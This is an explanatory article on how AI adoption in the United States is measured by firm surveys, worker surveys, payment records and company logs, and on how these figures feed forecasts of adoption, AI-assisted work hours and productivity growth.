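Weighting each rate by the corresponding share of firms gives an overall rate of about 19 percent. Weighting by share of employment instead gives about 31 percent, close to the 32 percent that Census Bureau researchers found in their second AI supplement. The choice of weights therefore accounts for about 12 points of a 60-point gap.

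The four size classes are broad, and AI use may be much higher among firms with 20,000 employees than among those with 300. But even if every firm in the largest class used AI, the employment-weighted rate would be only 66 percent.

The SBU's own figures also suggest that weighting has a modest effect, since the rate is still 69.4 percent when every firm counts equally. If the firms in the SBU used AI at the BTOS rates for their sizes, shown in the table, 27 percent would use it. The executives reported two and a half times that rate. Large firms alone can't account for the gap, because those with at least 250 employees gave only 27 percent of the responses. Even if all of them used AI, at least 58 percent of the smaller firms must have used it too.

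### Why executives report more

Part of the remaining gap comes from what each survey counts as AI. The SBU gave executives a list of seven kinds of technology, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and image processing. A factory with a welding robot could count as an AI user under this list, even though its manager might well answer no to the BTOS. Counting only text generation with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, lowers the SBU's employment-weighted rate from 78 to 54 percent.

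That still leaves a gap of 23 points between the SBU's 54 percent and the BTOS's 31 percent. The unexplained gap is larger if BTOS respondents also counted older kinds of machine learning, which the question covered.

Survey results could depend on who at the firm answers. Goldschlag reports an argument that executives know more about their firm's technology than the junior employees who may fill in government forms, but adds that researchers disagree about this. Even if every BTOS respondent who answered "do not know" worked for a firm that used AI, the firm-weighted rate would rise only from 18 to about 29 percent. Respondents who wrongly answer "no" could be a bigger problem, and nobody knows how many there are.

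Respondents may also disagree about how much use is worth reporting. Executives may be thinking of their own habits, and one who uses a chatbot even briefly will find it hard to say that the firm doesn't use AI. In the SBU, 35 percent used AI for up to an hour a week and another 29 percent for between one and five hours. Allen suggests another reason, that businesses in the BTOS may still think the Bureau wants to hear only about substantial use, as it did under the old wording. This is less likely, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the sample changes every year. Most businesses that answered in October 2026 had probably never seen the old question, and the rate was still only 25 percent.

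Firms that use AI may also be more willing to take part in a survey of executives. The SBU received 1,032 responses to its AI questions, compared with about 20,000 in each BTOS round. For selection alone to raise the rate from an expected 27 percent to 69 percent, firms that used AI would have to be six times as likely to take part as firms that didn't, which is implausible. To reach the SBU's equal-weighted rate for text generation, 46.4 percent, they would have to be about 2.3 times as likely. That is still a large difference, but it is more plausible as part of the explanation.

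Selection is probably stronger in some commercial surveys. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to a 2026 McKinsey survey said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Of the 1,719 respondents, 36 percent worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The result describes the kind of company that McKinsey surveyed and can't be generalised to the typical firm.

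Executives may also exaggerate their companies' use of AI. Allen points out that soon after chatbots became popular, companies were worried about security and employees may have been reluctant to admit using them, whereas senior leaders may now feel pressure to present AI as a way to become more efficient. The evidence is indirect. Executives expect larger productivity gains from AI than workers do, but they could sincerely believe this. If the pressure did shift from hiding AI use to overstating it, measured growth would also be too high.

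Employees' unapproved use of AI, often called "shadow AI", could help explain why workers report more AI use than firms do. It can't explain why executives report more than the BTOS, because managers in both surveys would be unaware of it. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* repeats a news report that nearly half of American employees use banned AI tools. If so, almost everyone who uses generative AI at work is breaking the rules, which is hard to believe when most executives say their firms use AI.

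### What the worker survey implies about firms

The RPS rate of 41 percent of workers using generative AI can help judge between the two firm surveys. The BTOS rates imply that firms using AI employ only 31 percent of workers. If so, even if every employee of those firms uses generative AI, another 10 percent of all workers must use it at firms that the BTOS counts as non-users. If only half of the employees at AI-using firms use it, that figure rises to about 26 percent of all workers, well over half of those who use generative AI. In the SBU, AI-using firms employ 78 percent of workers, so only about half of their employees would have to use generative AI to match the RPS rate.

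The comparison is imperfect because the RPS includes government employees and the BTOS does not. But it suggests that the BTOS rate is too low as a measure of whether anyone at a firm uses AI for work. The rate may still be a reasonable measure of whether firms use AI as a matter of policy, since it isn't obvious that "the business" has used AI when an accountant pastes a letter into a free chatbot.

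The RPS may be biased because the survey company Qualtrics recruits its respondents online and pays them, as Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. People who answer online surveys for money may be more comfortable with new technology than others of the same age and education. The economists weight the answers to match the official Current Population Survey on characteristics such as age, education and occupation, but this can't correct for an interest in technology. Stronger evidence for the RPS's reliability is that its results for ChatGPT use closely match those of a survey that selected people by home address and included some without internet access.

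Weighting lowered the estimate from another online survey, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey, which asked adults whether anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* (Ford and Ford, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the raw sample said yes, compared with 57 percent after weighting. In the same survey, 21 percent of adults reported household use for work projects, about half the worker rate in the RPS. Much of that difference could arise because the 21 percent is a share of all adults, including retired people and others without jobs.

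### Any use, weekly use and daily use

The 41 percent in the RPS includes people who rarely use generative AI. The polling company Gallup also asks workers how often they use AI, but offers different answer options.

| Share of US workers | RPS, November 2025 | RPS, second quarter of 2026 | Gallup, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | 40.7% | 45.2% | 50% (at least a few times a year) |
| At least once last week | 35.2% | 39.2% | – |
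| At least a few times a week | – | – | 28% |
| Daily | 12% | – | 13% |

Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* gives the newest RPS rate for any use, and the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the weekly rate. The Gallup results come from The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* gives the poll's dates.

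Gallup's rate for any use is probably higher than the RPS's partly because the Gallup survey covers all AI and offers "a few times a year" as an answer. Someone who used a chatbot twice last spring could choose that option but answer no to the RPS question, which offers only yes or no. The two surveys nearly agree on daily use, where people are less likely to differ over what counts.

Daily use can look much more common when it is measured as a share of generative AI users rather than of all workers. Allen cites a survey from December 2025 in which 33 percent of workers who used generative AI did so daily. According to Goldschlag, 36 percent of workers in that survey used generative AI at all. Multiplying the two gives 12 percent of all workers using it daily, the same as in the RPS.

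AI use grew at a similar rate in the year to November 2025 whether it was counted as any use (31 percent), weekly use (34 percent) or daily use (32 percent). Daily users made up about 29 percent of all users at both the start and end of the year, so on this measure AI had spread to more workers, but existing users were not using it more often.

The starting date had a much larger effect. The share of workers reporting any use fell from 33.3 percent in the first RPS round, in August 2024, to 31.0 percent in November. It grew by only 12 percent in the year from August, but by 31 percent in the year from November. Each round includes about 3,500 workers, so the 2.3-point fall is about twice its standard error and could be partly chance. Later annual comparisons show growth of 29 to 33 percent, which suggests that the 12 percent was unusual.

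Surveys can also measure the intensity of AI use task by task. Since August 2025 the RPS has shown workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which they perform and which they regularly use generative AI for. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Yet fewer than 3 percent of tasks have an adoption rate above 50 percent. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, workers use it for different parts of the job. The adoption rate among chief executives is near or above 80 percent, for example, but no task in the economy has a rate above 70 percent.

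### Estimating hours of AI-assisted work

Bick and colleagues also estimate the share of all work hours in which people use generative AI, a measure that experts have begun to forecast. Workers rarely know how many minutes they spent with a chatbot, so the survey offers ranges. According to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, people who used AI for work in the previous week say whether they did so on one workday, more than one or every workday. They then say how long they actively used it on those days, choosing from less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. Each pair of answers gives a lower and an upper bound, and the published estimate is the midpoint.

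This calculation uses four invented workers, who each work 40 hours over five days. "More than one" day means two to four days here, because "every workday" is a separate answer.

| Worker | Days used | Time per day | Lower bound | Upper bound | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Every workday | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1.25 hours | 5 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Ben | More than one | 1 to 4 hours | 2 hours | 16 hours | 9 hours |
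| Carla | One | Less than 15 minutes | 0 hours | 0.25 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Dev | None | – | 0 hours | 0 hours | 0 hours |
| Share of all 160 hours | | | 2.0% | 13.3% | 7.7% |

The upper bound is more than six times the lower one, and most of the uncertainty comes from Ben. Answers like Ben's are common. Nearly a third of recent users spent at least an hour using AI on each day they used it, according to early results in the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*. The midpoint of the one-to-four-hour range is too high if most people in that range are near the bottom, which seems likely because short sessions are more common than long ones.

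If that error stays the same, it won't affect measured growth much. But the ranges can also distort changes over time. If Ana's daily use rises 18 percent, from 55 to 65 minutes, she moves into the next range and her estimated use quadruples, from 37.5 minutes a day to 150. If her actual use then rises to nearly four hours, the estimate won't change.

The newest estimate is that generative AI assisted 6.3 percent of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. That share grew by more than half, while weekly use grew by 39 percent over roughly the same period. Most of the increase therefore came from more people using AI, and a smaller part from heavier use. If weekly users work average hours, they use AI for about 16 percent of their working time, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week.

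The estimates for separate groups of workers are much less reliable. Among production workers, the share of assisted hours rose from 1.9 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in the third quarter of 2025, fell to 3.7 percent in the next quarter, and returned to 5.7 percent in the one after. Factory work can't have changed that quickly. A forecaster with only the first four quarters of data would have seen the share triple within a year.

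Assisted hours are also different from hours saved. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, measure hours saved with a separate set of ranges that go up to "more than 4 additional hours". The latest estimate is that AI saves 2.2 percent of work hours, up from 1.6 percent. Workers therefore report saving about a third of an hour for every hour they use AI, but this figure depends on their guess of how long the work would have taken without it.

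The question about assisted hours covers only time spent "actively using" AI, so it leaves out most of the work of AI agents, which can run unsupervised. A programmer who spends ten minutes giving an agent instructions and then goes to a meeting has ten assisted minutes, even if the agent works for three hours. This is a sensible way to measure how people spend their time, but it will understate how much work AI does as agents become more common.

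### Businesses that pay for AI

Company records don't rely on what people remember. Ramp, which provides payment cards and bill payment to businesses, counts a customer as an AI adopter if it pays for an AI product or service during the month. TechInformed reports that this spending includes subscriptions to chatbots and coding agents, fees for using models, charged by the token (a small piece of text), and specialised computing. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports the latest adoption rate, for October 2026, as 56.8 percent.

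This is more than twice the BTOS rate for the same month. Except for those with subscriptions that nobody opens, businesses that pay for AI also use it, so the share that pays should be lower than the share that uses it. Because the share that pays is much higher, Ramp's customers must differ from other firms or the BTOS must miss many users, and both are likely.

Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* attributes the undercount to the old wording of the official question. But in December 2025, after the Bureau had widened the question, Ramp's own rate was 46.6 percent, still nearly 29 points above the Bureau's.

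Goldschlag argues that Ramp's data can't show national trends without reweighting, because its customers aren't representative. Suppose technology firms are 30 percent of a payment company's customers but 5 percent of all businesses, and that 85 percent of its technology customers pay for AI, compared with 45 percent of its other customers. The company's records would show an adoption rate of 57 percent. Reweighting by industry would lower it to 47 percent, but would not correct for the possibility that a restaurant that chooses new expense software is also more likely than other restaurants to try AI.

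Other features of the data make Ramp's rate too low. According to the FRED Blog, the rate misses free tools and AI features inside other software. In December 2025, 4.3 percent of Ramp's customers paid Google for AI, but Ramp warned that this figure probably left out many businesses that used Google's Gemini at no extra charge through their office software. The rate also misses workers who pay for a chatbot with a personal card.

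Ramp also changed its method in 2026 to capture more of what businesses spend with OpenAI and Anthropic. AI Directory reports that in an earlier edition of Ramp's figures, 34.4 percent of businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, which introduced the new method, gives 41 percent for Anthropic, up 2.5 points in a month, and 39.5 percent for OpenAI, down 0.1. Those changes imply that OpenAI led in the previous month, by 39.6 percent to 38.5, so the revision seems to have changed when Anthropic took the lead. Anyone who combined the old and new figures into one series would also think that OpenAI had gained 7 points, when its share was flat.

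Adding up the customers of each AI company would count many businesses twice. In October 2026, 44.8 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, which adds up to 85.4 percent. Since only 56.8 percent paid any AI company, at least 28.6 percent must have paid both, which is about half of the businesses that paid for AI.

Statistics based on payments also depend on the period over which a payment counts. JPMorganChase, which studies small businesses' payments, calls a business an adopter if it has ever paid for AI and a user if it pays during a given period. The number of adopters can't fall unless businesses leave the data. If 10 out of 100 businesses subscribe for the first time each year and all of them cancel after 12 months, the adoption rate reaches 50 percent after five years, while the share of current users stays at 10 percent. The adoption rate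 is useful for studying when businesses first try AI, but it is a poor measure of how many use it now.

Ramp now focuses on how intensively businesses use AI because, it says, the share using it is "rapidly approaching 100%". Its own rate of 56.8 percent doesn't support that claim, but its spending data show differences between firms that the adoption rate doesn't capture. In October 2026 the median firm spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the top 1 percent spent a median of $10,200. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive.

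Spending is an imperfect measure of intensity because prices change. Kharazian reports that the average price per token fell by 21 percent in a month, while spending on tokens rose by 2.1 percent for OpenAI and 0.5 percent for Anthropic. If prices fell equally for both, businesses bought over a quarter more tokens. Someone who looked only at spending would conclude that AI use had almost stopped growing. The number of tokens is also an imperfect measure, since average prices also fall when businesses switch to cheaper, less capable models.

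### Conversations and accounts

AI companies have the most direct records of use. The records show what people typed, so they don't depend on what people remember or what they think counts as AI. Goldschlag describes analyses published in 2025 in which researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft classified conversations with Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot by the work involved. In Anthropic's data, software development and writing made up about half of all use.

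But the unit of observation is the conversation, so a few heavy users can account for most of the total. If one programmer has 200 conversations in a week and ten nurses have one each, 95 percent of the conversations concern programming, although ten of the eleven users are nurses. The logs also exclude people who don't use AI. Anthropic's researchers found that 36 percent of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, but this doesn't show what share of the people in those occupations used it.

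The logs usually don't record the user's occupation, so researchers infer the kind of work from the text. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. A lawyer's request for help drafting a contract, for example, may look like ordinary editing. The ten most common tasks made up 46 to 61 percent of use in the companies' data, compared with 22 percent in the RPS. The three companies' task rankings also correlated weakly with one another and with the RPS, always below 0.4.

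This makes the logs a poor basis for estimating which occupations use AI most. They are better suited to measuring broad activities such as writing, the most common use in both OpenAI's data and earlier rounds of the RPS.

Calculating an adoption rate from such records requires converting accounts into people. Suppose 40 of 100 workers use AI. Of these, 15 have a personal account with one AI company and a work account with another, and the other 25 have one account each. Adding the two companies' accounts gives 55 users. Shared accounts lead to undercounting, because a team of ten with one login looks like a single person. People are even harder to count on free services that don't require an account, because the same person may appear as a new visitor on each device.

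A national estimate also requires an assumption about people the company can't observe. Suppose a software company's operating system runs on 60 percent of a country's computers, and the company sees AI use on 30 percent of those. If use is the same on the other computers, the national rate is 30 percent. If it is half as common there, the rate is 24 percent, and if it is twice as common, 42 percent. The company can't tell from its records which rate is right, however many computers they cover. Differences in market share could therefore change a ranking of countries even if people in all of them used AI equally.

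AI inside other products is hard to count in any of these records. When a customer-service program sends requests to an AI model, the model's developer may see one business customer, although thousands of employees use the program. The employees may not realise they are using AI, and their employer pays the software company, not the model's developer. In the Household Pulse Survey, about 20 percent of adults reported that their household used AI "integrated into another product", but that figure includes only people who had noticed the AI.

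## Forecasts built on AI adoption figures

About a quarter of American firms used AI in October 2026, according to the BTOS. Simple extrapolations from the survey's figures suggest that share will reach half between 2027 and 2031. The dates vary because the extrapolations use different survey answers, join them differently and assume different ceilings on adoption.

### When will half of American firms use AI?

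In a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the number of users per non-user grows by the same factor every year. Allen's figures for the old question, which covered only AI used in producing goods or services, imply a rate of about 5.7 percent in September 2024 and 9.6 percent a year later. The number of users per non-user therefore rose from 0.060 to 0.106, a factor of 1.76. When half of firms use AI there is one user per non-user, so:

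years to 50 percent = ln(1 / 0.106) / ln(1.76) = 4.0

Four years after September 2025 is September 2029. The table repeats the calculation with other figures from the same survey.

| Figures used | Start | End | Growth rate r | Half of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old question, September 2024 to September 2025 | 5.7% | 9.6% | 0.56 | September 2029 |
| Old and new questions joined as one series, to November 2025 | 5.7% | 17.3% | 1.06 | May 2027 |
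| New question, December 2025 to May 2026 | 17% | 20% | 0.48 | April 2029 |
| New question, November 2025 to early October 2026 | 17.3% | 24.6% | 0.50 | December 2028 |
| Old question with a ratio splice (× 1.73) | 9.9% | 16.6% | 0.60 | May 2028 |
| Old question with an additive splice (+ 7.3 points) | 13.0% | 16.9% | 0.31 | November 2030 |

These dates show how sensitive the method is, and none of them is a serious prediction. The May 2027 date is wrong because it counts the jump caused by the wider question as a year of very fast adoption. Splicing the series doesn't give a reliable date either, since the two splices give dates two and a half years apart.

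The third row uses 17 and 20 percent as its first and last values because Allwork.Space's *AI Is Changing Work More Slowly Than Leaders Expected* (2026) describes the rate as hovering between them. Rounding alone makes that estimate unreliable. Half of firms would use AI by August 2028 if the true values were 16.6 and 20.4 percent, but not until June 2030 if they were 17.4 and 19.6 percent. The fourth row is better because it covers twice as long a period and uses more exact figures.

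The forecast date also depends on the assumed ceiling. If no more than 60 percent of firms will ever use AI in production, the old series reaches 50 percent in March 2031 instead of September 2029. If the ceiling is below 50 percent, the series never reaches that level.

The first and third rows give similar dates but use different definitions of AI use, so neither date confirms the other. In September 2029, the first curve has half of firms using AI in production, and the third has 55 percent using it for any purpose. For both to be right, about nine in ten firms that use AI would have to use it in production. In the Census Bureau's second supplement, that share was at most 41 percent. It could rise, but probably not to 90 percent, so at least one of the two curves is likely to be wrong.

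### Asking firms what they expect

Forecasters can ask firms about their plans instead of fitting curves. Businesses report in the BTOS whether they expect to use AI within six months, and Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared their answers with the rates of use measured six months later. AI spread more slowly than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and lately at about the expected pace.

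Firms predicted AI use fairly accurately on average. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary of the same research, puts the typical error within 2 percentage points, with wide differences between industries. That error is small when a fifth of firms use AI, but in early 2024, when about 5 percent did, an error of 2 points would have been two fifths of the total.

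TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by over 25 percent in six months, but it grew by only 14 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile with the Census Bureau's published rates, which rose by nearly 50 percent between September 2023 and February 2024. The direction of the early forecasting error is therefore better established than its size. In the fourth quarter of 2025, over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

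The change of question also affects these comparisons. In July 2025, firms answered the old question about their plans for January 2026, but by January the Bureau was asking the new one. Anyone who compared the two answers would have concluded that firms had badly underestimated their own adoption. According to TechInformed, the research treats the change as a break in the data, so figures from before and after it cannot be compared directly.

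That is the right decision, but it leaves little recent evidence. When the paper came out in July 2026, only the expectations reported under the new question in late 2025 and at the start of 2026 could be checked against outcomes. Allen adds one favourable case from the old series. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the rate had reached that level by the end of June. Highfill and Samuels think firms may be learning to judge their uses for AI, but they want a longer series to confirm it.

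A correct total can also hide many individual mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 firms plan to use AI, 15 of them do, and 6 others start without having planned to. The total is 21, only one more than expected, although 11 firms predicted their own behaviour wrongly. This doesn't matter for a national forecast as long as the two kinds of mistake cancel out, but within industries they often don't. Professional services and finance, the two leading sectors in Allen's comparison, still underestimated their growth in the latest round.

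### The forecast that AI will assist 18 percent of work hours

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts that a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists made for the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 4 percent of American work hours at the end of 2025, 8 percent at the end of 2027 and 18 percent at the end of 2030. The median member of the public expected 10 percent in 2030.

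Murphy and colleagues compare the experts' forecast of 18 percent with a base of 4.1 percent in November 2024, which makes it a little over a fourfold rise. But the experts never saw that base. Their question gave the rate as 2.0 percent in September 2024, and from that base they were forecasting a ninefold rise.

Both numbers are midpoints between the lower and upper bounds in different versions of one study, the worker survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming. The 2.0 percent came from an early version. The question also included a later range of 1.3 to 5.4 percent, whose midpoint is 3.4 percent. A further revision raised the range to 1.6 to 6.6 percent, whose midpoint is 4.1 percent. The revisions alone therefore doubled the estimated share of assisted hours in late 2024.

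The revision makes the forecast for 2025 hard to judge. The median expert expected the rate to double in 15 months, from 2 to 4 percent, but the revised rate was already 4.1 percent in November 2024. The St. Louis Fed reports 6.3 percent for the second quarter of 2026, and steady growth between those dates would put the rate at about 5.5 percent at the end of 2025. By that estimate, the median expert underestimated the rate but overestimated its growth, which was about a third a year.

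The 2030 forecast is ambiguous in the same way. Reaching 18 percent requires growth of 42 percent a year from the old base or 28 percent a year from the new one. Assisted hours have been growing by 33 percent a year, so the forecast looks ambitious from the old base and cautious from the new one. If they keep growing at that rate, they will reach about 23 percent of the total at the end of 2030. If their share instead keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach about 13 percent.

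Under the written rule for settling the question, the institute will use a future version of the St. Louis Fed study if there is one, taking the midpoint if the study gives a range. Otherwise, its staff will choose a similar study based on criteria such as national coverage and whether it measures assisted work hours. If no study is acceptable, the panel will estimate the current value.

This rule guarantees an answer, but the survey method could still change. Suppose the economists replaced the ranges with a question about exact minutes and found that the midpoints had overstated AI use by a third. A result of 18 percent under the old method would become 13.5 percent. A downward revision proportionally as large as the upward one from 2.0 to 4.1 percent would turn 18 percent into about 9. The median expert gave only a one in four chance that the figure would fall below that level. A method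 change could also raise the figure, for instance if the survey began to count the hours an AI agent works alone.

One of the forecasters objected that the measure is ambiguous even if the survey never changes. If AI turns a five-hour legal brief into 30 minutes of work, it is unclear whether AI has assisted half an hour or five hours of work. If the saved time is spent on other things, the AI-assisted share of a 40-hour week is 1.25 percent by the first count and 12.5 percent by the second. The survey uses something close to the first. If a weaker AI had only halved the time for the brief, the survey would have recorded 2.5 hours, or 6.25 percent. Better AI can therefore lower the measured share, as can AI that eliminates a job altogether.

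The forecast is still more useful than a general statement that AI will transform work, because it specifies a country, a date and a source. The institute could reduce the forecast's weakness fairly easily by asking the economists to apply the 2025 formula to the 2030 answers, alongside any new formula, and settling the question on the 2025 formula. This would work if the survey still collected the answers that formula uses.

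### Has generative AI spread faster than computers?

Forecasters also use earlier technologies as a guide. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reported that 39 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, and suggested that it had spread faster than personal computers or the internet. The comparison counts from each technology's first mass-market product, which is ChatGPT (November 2022) for generative AI and the IBM PC (August 1981) for personal computers.

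The first results for use at work were closer than that conclusion implies. *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, describes the rates as similar, with 28 percent of workers using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release and 25 percent using a computer three years after the IBM PC's release. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) says instead that AI spread faster than the PC at work too.

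Part of the reason is probably a revision to the data. NBER puts the share of workers who had used generative AI in the previous week at 24.2 percent in August 2024, while the St. Louis Fed now gives 28.2 percent for the same quarter. The rate for any use has gone from 28 percent to 33.3 percent.

A fairer test compares the technologies at the same age. ChatGPT was three years old in November 2025, when 40.7 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The IBM PC was just over three years old in October 1984, when 24.6 percent of workers used a computer. Generative AI is clearly ahead, and it stays ahead if its age is counted from June 2020, when OpenAI gave software developers access to GPT-3, an earlier text generator. By that count, generative AI was 5.4 years old in November 2025. The IBM PC reached that age in early 1987, when about 30 percent of workers used a computer, if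 use grew steadily between the surveys of 1984 and 1989.

Computer use at work did not reach 40.7 percent until about 1991, nearly ten years after the IBM PC. Generative AI would lose its lead only if its start were dated to early 2016, long before there was anything for an ordinary office worker to use. Dating the PC era from an earlier machine makes AI's lead larger. PYMNTS's *Gen AI* points out that the first Apple computer came five years before the IBM PC, and that computer ownership reached half of American households only in 2000. That is 19 years after the IBM machine and 24 after Apple's.

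How often someone must use a technology to count as a user makes a larger difference. Weekly use of generative AI was 35.2 percent in November 2025, still well above the computer figure, but daily use was 12 percent. There is no daily figure for 1984, but if more than half of that year's computer users used one every day, daily use was higher for computers. That is plausible for the bank tellers and data-entry workers among them, but harder to judge for everyone else.

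The computer figures are also mismatched, because the launch date is for the personal computer but the 1984 figure includes people who used terminals connected to mainframes, which many offices had before 1981. The 24.6 percent therefore overstates how far the PC itself had spread in three years, and AI's true lead over the PC is wider. But for computers in general, the count should start around 1950, which means they took more than three decades to reach a quarter of workers. AI has the same problem, since banks and factories used machine learning long before ChatGPT. Generative AI seems to have spread fast partly because it is a new category with a recent starting date.

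Free access also affects comparisons with household ownership. A family that bought a computer in the 1980s spent a large sum, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. Generative AI also spread over computers and internet connections that people already had. This is a real advantage, not a flaw in the counting, but it makes quick early use weak evidence that people value AI more than they valued computers.

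*After the ChatGPT Moment*, from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, extrapolates from how long past technologies took to spread. It estimates a median of around ten years for a technology released in 2022, give or take about five years depending on whether the threshold is nearer 10 or 70 percent of the population. Weekly ChatGPT use reached 10 percent of Americans in just under two years and 30 percent about six months later. Only 7.4 percent used it daily the following March, but reaching 10 percent daily within a few years would still be much faster than the historical trend.

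The claim that generative AI spread unusually fast is therefore sound if adoption means any use or weekly use, but unproven if it means daily use at work. Fast early growth is weak evidence of how widely it will eventually be used, since computer use at work also grew quickly before it slowed after 1993.

### From adoption to productivity

Economists use adoption data to look for AI's effects on productivity, and the date of the data can determine the result. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, ranked 19 sectors by the share of firms using AI and called the top quarter AI-intensive. They then compared 61 industries within those sectors before and after the end of 2021. Their main measure was total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour, equipment and purchased inputs don't explain.

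| Average productivity growth per year | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 0.75% | 2.01% | +1.26 points |
| Other industries | 0.47% | –0.41% | –0.88 points |
| Difference | | | 2.15 points |

The result is large and statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.6 points. But about two fifths of it comes from a fall in productivity growth in the other industries. The method also assumes that, apart from AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount, which is a strong assumption for two years when the economy was still recovering from the pandemic.

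The table ranks sectors by AI use in 2022. Highfill and Samuels also ranked them by use in 2018, which changed only one of the AI-intensive sectors, replacing education with finance. Information, real estate, professional services and company management are on both lists. With that one change, the estimated effect on productivity, which was the main finding, was still positive but no longer significant.

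The 2022 ranking is closer to the years the study examines. The 2018 ranking identifies early adopters, who had more time to benefit, and productivity growth in 2022 can't have influenced it. Neither ranking reflects much chatbot use, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. If AI raised productivity that year, it was mostly through older kinds of machine learning.

The adoption data themselves are also fragile. Highfill and Samuels had to combine four surveys with different questions:

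| Year | Used AI | Did not know | Used AI, excluding "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.4% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| 2021 | 4.8% | Not offered | 4.8% |
| 2022 | 5.2% | 24.6% | 6.9% |
| 2023 | 4.4% | 14.4% | 5.1% |

AI use figures for 2023 aren't directly comparable with earlier ones, because the earlier surveys covered periods of one or three years and counted firms that had only tested AI, while the 2023 survey covered two weeks. This makes AI use seem to fall in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. The share of firms that answered "don't know" had also nearly quadrupled by 2022. AI use grew 53 percent from 2018 to 2022 if these firms are counted as non-users, and 89 percent if they are left out. If "don't know" answers were especially common in finance, they could explain why that sector dropped out of the top group. Highfill and Samuels recommend keeping the definition of AI and the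 answer options the same from year to year.

The source of the data can matter as much as its date. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, found that output had grown more strongly since 2020 where workers reported more AI use. They did not find this pattern in firms' answers to the BTOS. The BTOS data was far less detailed, distinguishing only industries, while the worker data distinguished industries within each state, so the different results don't prove that workers are the better source. Makridis and colleagues call their results descriptive, and faster-growing businesses may be quicker to try AI.

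### Adoption as an input to growth forecasts

Some growth forecasts rely on assumptions about AI adoption. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that AI could add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The size of the gain depends on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. Daron Acemoglu, who expects few tasks to be profitable to automate in the near term, estimates a gain of about 0.07 points.

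A simplified version of such a model shows how the definition of adoption enters:

productivity gain = share of work AI could help with × adoption × saving where firms use it

Suppose AI could help with 40 percent of work and cut costs by a quarter wherever people use it. Full adoption would then raise productivity by 10 percent. The next table uses recent American figures for the adoption rate.

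| Adoption figure | Rate | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 18% | 1.8% |
| Workers using generative AI | 41% | 4.1% |
| Workforce whose employer uses AI | 78% | 7.8% |
| Assisted hours, as a share of hours AI could help with (6.3 / 40) | 16% | 1.6% |

The figure in the last row is the right input for the model, which multiplies adoption by an amount of work. The other figures count a firm or a worker as a full adopter after a single use. Using the 78 percent figure instead would overstate the gain almost fivefold. As a rough check, the 2.2 percent of hours that workers report saving is closer to the last row than to the second or third.

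The timing of adoption also affects annual growth. Suppose a forecaster used the firm rate anyway and assumed that it would rise from 17.3 to 50 percent. The formula then gives a productivity gain of about 3.3 percent. In the joined series, the rate reaches 50 percent in May 2027, within a year and a half, so the gain adds 2.2 points a year to growth. At the growth measured by the new question alone, it does so in December 2028, and the gain adds about 1.1 points a year. The change of wording would therefore double the forecast annual gain during the rise to 50 percent.

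Karger and colleagues asked economists and other groups to forecast growth directly. The median respondent in each group expected American GDP to grow by about 2.5 percent a year, somewhat above official projections. In a scenario where AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, experts expected annual growth of around 4 percent.

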